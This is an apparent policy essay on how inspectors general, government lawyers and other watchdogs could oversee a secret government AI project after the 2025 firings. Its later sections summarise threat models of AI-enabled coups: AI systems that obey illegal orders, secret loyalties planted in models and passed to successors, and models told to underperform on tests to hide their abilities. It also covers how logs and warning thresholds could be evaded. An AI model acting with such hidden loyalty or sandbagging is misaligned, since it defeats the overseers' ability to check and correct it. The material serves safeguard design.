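Voters re-elected Bush in November 2004 without knowing that the program existed. *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless interceptions in December 2005, and Bush then acknowledged that part of the program. The newspaper reported the hospital visit a few weeks later, but Comey gave the first detailed public account only in May 2007, when he testified to the Senate. That August the attorney general confirmed that there had been other activities but did not describe them.

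The legal opinions remained secret for longer. When the inspectors general published their unclassified report in July 2009, the National Security Archive, a research institute, was still suing for the memos behind the program, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). Congress received a full classified report at the same time, but the public saw parts of it only after *The New York Times* sued, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General announced. The American Civil Liberties Union's copy of the Offices of Inspectors General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), released in March 2016, is catalogued as covering data about phone calls, internet use and locations as well as the content of communications.

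In this case, lawyers inside the government constrained the president long before Congress as a whole or the courts could have. But secrecy also hid their objections from anyone who might have supported them.

### The interrogation memos

In 2002 legal review had the opposite result. On 1 August Bybee signed two opinions that Yoo had helped to draft, one for the White House and one for the CIA. The first interpreted the federal law against torture so narrowly that physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death. It also suggested that the law might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president had ordered as commander in chief. The second approved waterboarding and other techniques for one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah.

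The approval helped protect the CIA's interrogators from prosecution, as Gonzales had expected. They could point to a written opinion from the Justice Department, and in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within its limits. The department's ethics office concluded that Yoo and Bybee, who wrote the opinion, had committed professional misconduct, but in 2010 a senior career official overruled that finding and said they had used poor judgment. By then Bybee had been a federal appeals judge for years.

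Goldsmith withdrew the first opinion in June 2004 and resigned soon afterward. That December the office replaced it with an opinion that interpreted the torture law more broadly but still allowed the techniques, and it approved them again in 2005.

Bybee told investigators that Yoo "became the White House's guy" on national security. Goldsmith, Comey and Philbin were also Republican appointees, so sharing a president's politics doesn't always lead lawyers to approve his plans. The office had the same rules in 2002 and 2004, and differed mainly in who held the jobs and how many of them could read the file. It was also slow to correct its opinions. In January 2009 Steven Bradbury, a senior official in the office, declared that several claims in its opinions from 2001 to 2003 no longer reflected its views, including Yoo's claim that FISA didn't restrict the president.

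In early 2003, the Pentagon was considering harsh methods for interrogating prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The armed services' top military lawyers objected in writing that the methods could break military law and expose American troops to similar treatment. The Pentagon approved some of the methods anyway. In 2004, Congress made it illegal for Defense Department officials to interfere with these officers' ability to give independent legal advice.

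### Changes since 2025

The 2004 law protects the advice but not the adviser's job. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who would obstruct the commander in chief's orders. He did not publicly point to any bad advice. A secretary may prefer advisers who look for lawful ways to carry out a policy, and has reason to complain if they only refuse. But the new lawyers would know what had happened to their predecessors.

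That same month Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees in their official work. No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the government's position without permission. Gonzales had claimed much the same authority for the president in March 2004, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions already bound most agencies. The order made that authority a standing rule and applied it to independent agencies.

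Agency lawyers can still warn their superiors in private, and the order settles only questions on which the president or the attorney general has taken a view. Once either has done so, a lawyer who refuses to sign a document or argue a case is disobeying a written order, which gives the government grounds to dismiss them.

Resignation also seems to have become a weaker check on the president. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting United States attorney in Manhattan, resigned rather than drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Several other prosecutors also resigned. The Justice Department found a lawyer to sign the dismissal request, and a judge later dismissed the case. The resignations were public from the start, so the threat of exposure, which had probably worked on Bush, could not work here.

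The administration has also dismissed career lawyers, claiming that Article II, the part of the Constitution on the presidency, overrides civil service law. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes legal challenges from Justice Department lawyers, immigration judges and FBI agents. One of the lawyers is Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and James Comey's daughter, whom the department fired in 2025. On 26 October 2026 a district judge ruled that her dismissal violated the separation of powers, federal administrative law and her right to due process. In *Quick Take*, a post for Justice Connection, an advocacy group for the department's employees, Ricketts (2026) counts hundreds of lawsuits over the administration's treatment of federal workers.

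### *Jackler* and civil service protection

Most career lawyers in the government have had the same protection from removal as other civil servants. Under the law, as quoted by Lawfare, an agency may remove them "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service." It must normally give them notice and a chance to reply, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A case about two immigration judges has now put that protection in doubt.

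Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch were assistant chief immigration judges, Justice Department employees who decide whether the government may deport people. The department fired both on 14 February 2025, effective that day, without giving a reason. According to Ricketts, the evidence shows that officials had mistaken them for probationary employees. Jackler and Jaroch appealed, and an administrative judge ordered the department to restore them to their jobs. The department put them back on the payroll but kept them from working while it asked the full Board to reverse the order.

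The Board ruled against them on 20 March 2026. Its reasoning, in Merit Systems Protection Board's *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026), has two steps:

1. It asked whether the employees were inferior officers. It decided that they were, because they hold permanent posts, issue subpoenas, run hearings and decide cases, much like other agency judges whom the Supreme Court had called officers.
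2. It asked whether they had only limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. It found that they did not fit that description, because their rulings can become the government's final word and immigration decisions affect foreign relations. In its view, Congress therefore could not protect them from removal.

The Board concluded that it had no jurisdiction, although the judges and the department had both said it did. An employee who loses on this ground loses the protection against dismissal without cause, and the Board will not consider whether the agency followed the required procedure.

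Under the Board's ruling, an agency still can't escape review just by invoking Article II, and each employee may ask the Board to decide whether the protections apply. But both of the Board's members were Republicans because Trump had fired its only Democrat, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Immigration Judge Firings Upheld in Boost for Trump Worker Cuts*. The Board has since applied the ruling to 11 more immigration judges.

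The second step of the reasoning is the weakest. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Perkins* that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers "as it deems best for the public interest," and did not mention limited duties. The Board took the limited-duties condition from *Seila Law*, where the Court was describing its earlier cases. Ricketts argues that the case closely resembles *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Court in effect accepted job protection for patent judges after giving their superior the power to review their decisions. The Board distinguished *Arthrex* by saying that superiors have less power to review immigration judges, but it conceded that both an appeals board and the attorney general can review their decisions.

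The Board's defenders can now cite *Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided three months after the Board's opinion, though the ruling left the position of inferior officers open. Joel Alicea, a law professor at Catholic University, told CBS News that if all executive power belongs to the president, it is hard to see why the rule would stop at principal officers. Members of Congress who filed a brief against the Board, however, warned that its reasoning has no clear limit, according to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*.

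The immigration judges appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the Board. In June 2026 the court agreed to have all its judges hear the case instead of the usual panel of three (Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026)). According to its own rules, the court will almost never grant such a request. It set the argument for 10 December 2026, and lawyers on both sides expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

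The Board did not discuss lawyers, but its test would probably give less protection from removal to those with more influence over decisions. A prosecutor who brings charges or a senior lawyer who sets a department's position acts for the government in a way similar to an immigration judge issuing a ruling. A lawyer who only writes advice has a better claim to be an ordinary employee.

Job protection doesn't explain what happened in 2004, because Ashcroft, Comey and Goldsmith were political appointees whom Bush could have dismissed that week. They could risk losing their posts, and their departure would have made the news. A career lawyer who objects alone is less able to risk dismissal and would attract less attention by leaving. But career staff outlast administrations and are more likely to know when a plan contradicts earlier advice, so losing them would make it easier for a president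 to rely on one sympathetic lawyer.

### Lawyers at the intelligence agencies

The civil service law at issue in *Jackler* does not cover employees of the CIA or of the office of the director of national intelligence. Under the National Security Act, the heads of both agencies may dismiss anyone when they consider it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States." In 1988 the Supreme Court held that judges can't review that judgment, although they can hear claims that a firing violated the Constitution.

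Nineteen intelligence officers relied on that exception in 2025. Most had been working temporarily on diversity programs when Trump ordered agencies to close those programs. The agencies put the officers on leave and then told them they would lose their jobs, without accusing any of misconduct or poor work. A CIA regulation that both agencies follow allows employees whose positions are no longer needed to seek another post and appeal internally, but the CIA refused to let the officers do either.

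On 2 July 2026, two of three Fourth Circuit judges sided with the officers in *John Doe 1 v. Office of the Director of National Intelligence*. Judge Nicole Berner wrote that the officers had no right to keep their jobs but did have a right to the two procedures, because the regulation requires the agencies to provide them. The agencies must also get the trial court's permission before carrying out the dismissals, so that the judge can check that they have followed the rules.

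Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented, noting that the same regulation lets a director dismiss anyone "without regard to any procedural steps." He read the procedures as binding only on lower officials. The majority replied that the rights apply even when the order comes from the top. The regulation's text gives Niemeyer a serious argument, but the full court refused to rehear the case on 3 November 2026, with only one judge voting for a rehearing (Varona (2026), in *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*). In opposing a rehearing, the officers had told the court that the ruling had limited application beyond their case (Foretek (2026), in *CIA Officers Urge 4th Circ. To Reject DEI Firings Rehearing*).

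If either agency eliminated a lawyer's post, the ruling would also give that lawyer time and a hearing, but not job security. The director who ordered the dismissal also decides the appeal. The rights come from an internal regulation, which an agency could presumably rewrite for future cases. The regulation also denies the appeal to anyone dismissed for losing access to classified information. A director who wanted to remove a lawyer could therefore revoke the lawyer's clearance first, and courts have long been reluctant to review such decisions.

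## Which watchdogs could reach a government AI project

An inspector general can investigate only their own agency, so a president who chose where to put a government AI project would also choose who could investigate it. If the project were at the Commerce Department, the secretary couldn't stop the inspector general from investigating. At the Pentagon, the secretary could forbid the investigation. If the president ran the project from the White House, no inspector general could investigate it.

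### Possible hosts

The table covers the most likely hosts for a government AI project and two real arrangements from autumn 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary safety agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Super Intelligence Force is a panel led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

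| Host | Who could investigate | Who could block the inquiry | Who could fire the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Its inspector general | The secretary of defense, if the inquiry needs operational plans, intelligence or similar secrets | The president |
| National Security Agency | Its inspector general | The secretary of defense, after consulting the director of national intelligence | The president |
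| CIA | Its inspector general | The CIA's director | The president |
| Energy Department | Its inspector general | Nobody, but the secretary can withhold nuclear secrets and intelligence | The president |
| Commerce Department | Its inspector general | Nobody | The president |
| White House | Congress or a prosecutor, but no inspector general | The president, by refusing to cooperate, or the attorney general, by not appointing a prosecutor | The attorney general, in the case of a prosecutor |
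| Private laboratory under contract | The inspector general of the agency that signed the contract | That agency's head, if the law gives them the power | The president at large agencies, the agency's head at smaller ones |
| Super Intelligence Force | The inspectors general of its members' agencies, each for their own agency | The heads of those agencies, if the law gives them the power | The president, except at the Federal Trade Commission, where the commissioners decide |
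| Companies that signed the Accord | Independent auditors | The company, since the Accord is voluntary | Presumably the company |

Before firing any of these inspectors general, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice, the rule that Trump ignored in 2025.

On paper, Commerce would be the most open host, so a president who wanted secrecy would have little reason to choose it. The Energy Department is more plausible because it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and has powerful computers and staff with clearances. Its inspector general could examine what a project cost, how managers tested a model and who could use it, unless the records contained nuclear secrets or intelligence. But if engineers had trained the model on weapons data, the secretary might treat it as a nuclear secret, in which case the inspector general could see the paperwork but not the model.

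Under a separate rule in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, the secretary of defense may stop an audit or investigation at any of the Defense Department's four big intelligence agencies to protect "vital national security interests." The secretary must give four congressional committees the reasons within seven days. At two of these agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the director also appoints the inspector general and can dismiss them, so the watchdog for an AI project there would depend on the agency's director for their job.

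If a private laboratory did the work, the inspector general of the agency paying for it could subpoena the laboratory's documents. Most inspectors general can't make its engineers testify, though the Pentagon's can. *House Report 115-799* describes a bill from the 2017–18 Congress, never enacted, that would have let inspectors general compel testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees. That power could have helped the inspectors general who reviewed George W. Bush's surveillance program, since several former officials declined to talk to them.

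The other internal watchdogs would fill few of these gaps. The privacy board reviews only actions against terrorism, and Patel thinks its mission and resources would have to grow significantly before it could oversee national security AI in general. The Intelligence Oversight Board could look into a project at an intelligence agency, but it would report its findings to the president. Every host has lawyers who could object to a plan early, but their superiors could overrule them.

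### The White House has no inspector general

The Inspector General Act lists the departments, agencies and smaller bodies that must have an inspector general, from the Pentagon to Amtrak. Most other bodies count as a "Federal entity" and must at least report their audits to Congress every year. That definition excludes the Executive Office of the President, which includes the president's closest advisers, so that office doesn't have to file even the yearly report. The definition also excludes the CIA, but the CIA has an inspector general under its own statute.

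*White House Inspection* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, confirms that no inspector general has authority to investigate wrongdoing in the White House. Congressional committees and prosecutors with some independence have done most of that work, but only the prosecutors have reliably been able to compel testimony. Jack Smith, the special counsel who investigated Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election, compelled testimony from former Vice President Mike Pence and former chief of staff Mark Meadows after a House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol had failed to get it from either.

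A prosecutor looks for crimes, however, and the attorney general decides whether to appoint one. An AI project might be reckless or badly supervised without being criminal. If the president directed it personally, he might also be immune from prosecution under *Trump v. United States*. Congress would then be the remaining watchdog, but it depends on the White House for information about secret programs.

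In July 2025 Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an inspector general for the Executive Office, according to his office's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Bill to Install Inspector General in the Executive Office* (2025). Members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Executive Office still had no inspector general when *White House Inspection* appeared a year later.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

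The two arrangements of autumn 2026 show how the administration was organizing its dealings with AI, and neither included an internal watchdog. They are not government AI projects themselves, since they don't build or operate AI systems.

Trump announced the Force on 4 October. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its task is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World," in Trump's words (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of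 Super Intelligence Force*). The announcement did not mention any authority or oversight duty (El Cronista, *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*).

An inspector general at each member's agency could ask what that agency had done for the Force. Several could work together, as five did when they reviewed Bush's surveillance program. But if the members made a decision in a meeting with Wiles, the inspectors general would have no authority over the White House's part in it. Officials who promote a technology may also judge it poorly. Patel made this point about the chief AI officers at national security agencies, who must both encourage the use of AI and make sure it is well tested and respects people's rights.

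The Accord concerns the companies, which agreed to use "independent auditors" to check whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to the Hindustan Times. Nothing published by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing the agreement, which does not seem to be legally binding.

The auditors' test would also miss the danger a president might pose. If engineers designed a system to carry out a president's orders without checking whether they were legal, and it did so, it would be working as they intended.

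### The double black box

In Just Security Ashley Deeks argues that the two parts of her "double black box," official secrecy and opaque AI, make each other worse. This affects four things an overseer wants to know:

- **Whether an action was legal.** It is already hard to discover unlawful activity in a classified program. Overseers would also have to work out whether the use of a particular AI tool complied with the law.
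- **Whether it was a good decision.** They would need to judge the quality of the system's predictions as well as the officials' judgment.
- **Who was responsible.** The fault might lie with the official who accepted a recommendation, the office that bought the system or the company that trained it.
- **How the government justifies it.** Officials can already decline to explain a decision because it is classified. They could now add that nobody knows why the system recommended it.

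The CIA's inspector general could reconstruct the interrogation program from cables, tapes and interviews. Investigators might learn less from interviews about a government AI project, because an official who had followed an AI system's advice could answer every question honestly and still be unable to explain the decision.

Deeks still considers it "crucial to rely heavily" on inspectors general and executive branch lawyers, but expects both to find the work harder. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, she said of lawyers, allies, states and technology companies that "none of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight" (quoted in Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

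She also thinks that courts and Congress struggle because they lack the executive branch's expertise, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch and could in principle borrow its experts, but the people who best understand a secret AI system would usually be the ones who built it.

Congress might not know which incidents to investigate. Patel summarizes Deeks's concern that legislators may never learn whether an AI tool helped write an intelligence report or how far a weapon acted on its own. Many members of both parties also see AI as the key to competing with China, which gives them less reason to scrutinize it.

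Deeks's argument is mostly a prediction based on how secrecy has hampered oversight in the past. The prediction is reasonable, but it assumes that AI systems will stay hard to interpret and that they leave less useful evidence than people do. The second assumption is doubtful if someone keeps good records.

### When nobody is left to refuse

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, worries about a more deliberate abuse. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out policy, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell someone. In December 2024, some South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. In 2004, Bush changed his surveillance program after senior officials prepared to resign.

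If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. Forethought describes three ways this could help someone seize power, and each would weaken a different part of a watchdog's work.

The most direct method is to replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A president could make a legitimate case for this, since he commands the armed forces and directs the executive branch. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders. If AI systems replaced staff, an inspector general would lose the employees who file complaints. A lawyer's threat to resign would also count for less if the work could go on without the lawyer's colleagues.

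A system might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. An executive could have AI systems build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. An inspector general could read all of such a system's written instructions and find nothing wrong. The president might be the victim. In another scenario, the head of a government AI project secretly makes the military's systems loyal to himself and uses them to surround the White House.

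The third danger is that a few officials keep the most powerful AI systems for themselves. They could use these systems to plan election campaigns, find legal loopholes, watch opponents or break into other computers. In one scenario, a president uses this advantage to stage a cyberattack, blames a foreign country, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Officials could hide a system's abilities by telling it to do badly on tests, so an inspector general might not know there was anything to investigate.

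All of this depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the argument, and the first two dangers also require governments to rely on AI in important institutions. Forethought offers the scenarios as illustrations and does not estimate how likely they are. Governments have begun to rely on AI to some extent. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in its raid on Venezuela's president and to help choose targets in Iran.

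Engineers could train AI staff to refuse illegal orders, and these systems might refuse more reliably than employees who are afraid of losing their jobs. Forethought expects public pressure for such training, especially in the military. Whether the systems would refuse depends largely on who writes their instructions and who can change them later. In a government project, those people would probably be officials whom the president can dismiss.

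A less extreme version seems more likely in the near term. If AI did most of the work on a secret program, fewer people would know about it and be able to alert an inspector general, even if nobody had planned it that way. The CIA's inspector general learned about the interrogation program because an official came to his office.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor who suspected an AI system of having a secret loyalty would have to examine the system itself. Forethought calls this an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. It recommends giving auditors full access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code, the history of changes to that code and other records. Alignment auditing is still immature, and Forethought wants more research on it.

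The Inspector General Act gives an inspector general a right to the agency's records, which would include most of this documentation. It is less clear whether that right extends to running experiments on a model, especially one on a contractor's computers. An inspector general would also need to know that the model they tested was the one in use. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model when its training ends, so that anyone can later check it for changes.

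Logs matter more for the kind of misconduct that inspectors general usually investigate. A log could show who used a system, what they asked for and what it did. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they record their work automatically and often write out their reasoning. It says other AI systems can search that reasoning for suspicious behavior. If the written reasoning is accurate, an inspector general might learn more from it than from an interview.

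But watchdogs can only review logs that someone has kept. Government contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, meaning the company deletes what government users type and what the system replies. This protects secrets, but it also means that only the government could have a copy. Unless a law required it to keep records, an agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose not to.

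Testing a model also takes computing power, and the project would control most of it. An inspector general who had to ask the project for time on its machines would reveal what they were testing and when. They might also need AI tools nearly as good as the project's, because, as Forethought warns, auditors with much weaker AI might miss a well-hidden loyalty in a model. If the government ran the country's only advanced project, nobody else in the country would have comparable tools. An audit that used the project's own AI would rely on systems that might share that loyalty.

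An inspector general's office would need people with security clearances who understand how these models work. The Partnership for Public Service found that the offices have been losing staff. Patel wants Congress to make sure that agencies' internal oversight offices have staff dedicated to evaluating AI.

### If the president fired the inspector general

Suppose the Pentagon runs a secret AI project, and an engineer reports that it carries out some orders without the required legal review. The inspector general opens an inquiry. The next day the White House fires the inspector general by email, without notice. If events then followed the pattern of 2025, they would go roughly like this:

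1. **The same week:** Pentagon managers cut off the inspector general's computer access. The deputy takes over, and the inquiry legally stays open.
2. **By day 15:** The deputy gives Congress a list of the office's projects, as the 2022 law requires. Some members of Congress now know about the inquiry, unless the deputy has closed it.
3. **At any point:** The secretary of defense forbids the inquiry. Congress may wait two months for the reasons.
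4. **Around day 20:** The inspector general sues.
5. **After eight months:** A judge rules that the firing broke the law but doesn't return the inspector general to office, as happened in *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Meanwhile the project's AI would have improved. METR, a research organization, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time. METR bases the length on how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. The growth over any period is therefore:

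growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

Eight months is two doublings, so the length of task the system could handle would quadruple. If it could handle a 16-hour task (two working days) on the day of the firing, it could handle a 64-hour task (eight working days) by the day of the ruling.

| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-day notice that the law requires | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
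| The 2025 firings to Judge Reyes's ruling | 8 | 2 | 4 times |
| Helgerson's review of the interrogation program | 16 | 4 | 16 times |
| The 2025 firings to Reyes's order of July 2026 | 18 | 4.5 | About 23 times |

Helgerson's review took 16 months although nobody fired him or forbade the work. An inspector general protected from removal could therefore still finish a report on a system that the project had long since stopped using.

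The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Over eight months, task length would grow 6.6-fold at the faster rate and 2.4-fold at the slower one. The calculation also assumes that a secret project would improve as fast as commercial models, which nobody outside it could check. Courts can be quicker, too. A judge returned Hampton Dellinger to the Office of Special Counsel within days, but he had for-cause protection from removal, and he lost the post again within a month.

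Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the 64-hour figure is an extrapolation that METR couldn't currently confirm. A longer time horizon also doesn't show that a system is more dangerous or that anyone is misusing it. A far more capable system might do no harm, while a determined official could do great harm with one that does four-hour tasks.

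The delay would damage some kinds of evidence more than others. Technical tests would have to start again on the new model. Emails showing who told the engineers to skip legal review would be just as useful after eight months, if nobody had deleted them.

### The case for letting the president fire a watchdog

Unlike the president, inspectors general are not elected. If no one could dismiss them, they might pursue a grudge, leak secrets or stop useful work, and voters could do nothing about it. *White House Inspection* favors more independent investigation of presidents but takes this objection seriously, arguing that no single body can combine independence, accountability, neutrality, the power to investigate and the power to punish.

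The independent counsels of 1978 to 1999 are its main example. Many worked without controversy, but critics accused Lawrence Walsh, who investigated the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Kenneth Starr, who investigated President Bill Clinton, of partisanship and abuse of office. The Justice Department, which had once supported the law that created the position, wanted it to expire. More recent special counsels have had less independence and have also faced attacks from both parties.

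AI strengthens the objection because an auditor with full access to a powerful model is one more person who could steal or misuse it. And if the head of the project were plotting to seize power, as in Forethought's scenario, the president would need to be able to dismiss that person at once, along with any inspector general who was helping. Forethought also accepts that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, which is a drawback because "democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition."

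Even watchdogs the president can fire sometimes achieve something. Joseph Cuffari was investigating a $220 million advertising campaign by Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem when he complained to Congress of obstruction at the department. Trump fired Noem in connection with the campaign. Executive Functions suggests that the inquiry succeeded because the White House already wanted her gone. If so, the case supports the view that inspectors general help presidents control their subordinates, but is weak evidence that they can restrain a president.

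The comparison with independent counsels is imperfect, because a counsel could bring criminal charges, while an inspector general can only investigate, make recommendations and refer cases to prosecutors. An inspector general who couldn't be fired would therefore be less dangerous than Kenneth Starr's critics thought he was. Giving the inspector general access to a powerful AI model would increase the danger, but the government could limit that access without letting the president end the inquiry at will.

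Elections are also a slow check on AI. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, it would double 12 times in a four-year presidential term, growing about 4,000-fold. That pace may well not last, but even at half of it, the length would double six times between presidential elections. A president in a second term also can't run again.

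## Safeguards that do not depend on one official keeping the job

When Trump fired inspectors general in January 2025, the programs they audited continued. A safeguard would last longer if dismissing the official also stopped the program, or if the president could not dismiss the official. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed designs of both kinds. A president who controlled a government AI project could try to defeat any of these safeguards by dismissing the people who run it, denying them access, cutting off their funding, or ignoring them.

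### Votes that the project would need

*Slaughter* ended for-cause protection at the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service lists several options Congress still appears to have. Congress could take powers back from an agency or break it up. It could require the Senate's consent for more posts, including inferior ones such as a project's head of testing. It could also make an agency follow set procedures before acting, or require more of its members to be present or agree.

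The voting rules suit an AI project best. Suppose Congress put the project under a five-member commission, with three seats for the president's party, and required four votes before engineers could train or deploy a major model. At least one member from the other party would have to agree. If the president fired both of the other party's members, the remaining three couldn't cast four votes, and the project would stop until the Senate confirmed replacements.

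If such a law required approval from four-fifths of the members *currently serving*, the three who remained could immediately approve everything. The law would also have to bar acting members. It would have to cover large AI projects anywhere in the government, or the president could move the work to an agency without a commission.

Vacancies helped the president at the privacy board because the board only reviews what others do. They would hurt him at a commission whose votes the project needed, and cutting that commission's budget would do him little good. He could still order the engineers to go ahead without a vote, and they would have to choose whether to obey him or the commission.

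The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Two members could hold up an urgent project over an unrelated grievance. The rules also offer little protection when the president's party controls the Senate, which confirmed five new inspectors general in a single vote in December 2025.

### A signature before the money

Congress could instead bar the project from spending money or deploying a model until a named official certified that the project had met certain conditions, such as completing a legal review and keeping logs. If the official refused and the president fired them, the project would still lack the required certification.

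A president could look for someone else to sign, as George W. Bush did in March 2004 when his White House counsel certified a surveillance program in place of the Justice Department. A law requiring the attorney general's signature would have prevented that, but Bush could still have replaced the attorney general. Requiring signatures from two agencies, with written reasons sent to Congress, would make it harder for a president to find officials willing to sign.

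A condition on spending has a built-in consequence that the notice requirement for inspectors general lacks, because the executive branch may spend only what Congress has appropriated. Officials who knowingly spend more commit a crime. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and a court could intervene only if someone had the right to sue. A private partner could also keep working with its own money, so the law would need to restrict deployment as well as spending.

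Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar for companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. If the same system covered a government project, the administration would be certifying its own work through an agency whose head the president could probably dismiss.

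### Reports that nobody has to decide to send

The acting director of national intelligence was able to hold back the Ukraine complaint in 2019 because he was responsible for forwarding it. An official has less room to withhold a report that is due on a fixed date or after a defined event.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes three triggers for reports inside a government project to build AI that matches people at most mental work. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. They would also report whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time the project increased its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) by a set multiple. In 2025, the multiples at which leading companies had promised to test their models ranged from two at OpenAI to six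 at Google DeepMind.

For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence warnings to top officials. In its first year it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. But she proposes sending the warnings to the project's leaders, its risk teams and the president. If the president were misusing the project, Congress would have to receive them too.

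Forethought's *Policy ideas* article proposes that the law require logs of all government AI use and make them federal records, which officials can't lawfully destroy at will. Software would then report suspicious activity directly to a congressional committee or to a court like the one that supervises national security surveillance. The article suggests adding these rules to the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, because that is easier than passing a separate law.

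If software sent scheduled reports to a congressional committee, there would be no official to fire, and Congress would notice if a report failed to arrive. The weak point is the software, because an engineer could raise the threshold for a warning and the committee would see only that the warnings had stopped. Too many warnings would also be dangerous, since a committee that received hundreds of false alarms would probably stop reading them. A missed deadline also does not force Congress to respond. Inspectors general's reports reached the public weeks late in 2026, and little happened.

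### The Government Accountability Office

The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, serves a 15-year term. The president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent but can't dismiss one. Congress can remove one by impeachment or by a joint resolution that gives one of several causes listed in the law. Because a joint resolution goes to the president for signature, the second method requires either his agreement or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

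That security also limits the comptroller general's powers, as *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) shows. A 1985 law on the federal deficit had let the comptroller general determine spending cuts that the president would then have to make. The Supreme Court struck down this power, reasoning that an official whom Congress can remove answers to Congress, and that Congress may not control the execution of the laws. The comptroller general can therefore report that an AI project is breaking the law, but Congress can't give the office the power to shut the project down.

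*Slaughter* requires officials with substantial executive power to answer to the president, and *Bowsher* bars officials who answer to Congress from having that power. Together, the rulings leave Congress little room to create an official who can stop a president's program but whom the president can't fire. The Federal Reserve's governors are the main exception the Court has accepted.

The president can't fire the head of the Government Accountability Office, so a president who wanted to weaken its oversight would try to restrict its access to records. The law gives the office a right to agency records and lets it sue for them, but it can't sue over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An AI project at the National Security Agency might easily fit that description. Congress also controls the office's budget, and agencies can decline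 the office's recommendations.

The office has reviewed urgent technology programs before. Hastings-Woodhouse cites its 2021 report on Operation Warp Speed, the partnership between government and companies that developed Covid-19 vaccines. She doubts that either the office or the inspectors general have the expertise to judge how an advanced AI project manages risk. Forethought wants Congress to expand the office's capacity to audit AI in national security.

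### Judges

Federal judges serve for life, and neither the president nor Congress can cut their pay. Unlike the comptroller general, they can give orders. The lawsuits over the 2025 firings were slow because they began after the president had acted, but judges can also be involved before the government acts, as when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certain surveillance before it begins.

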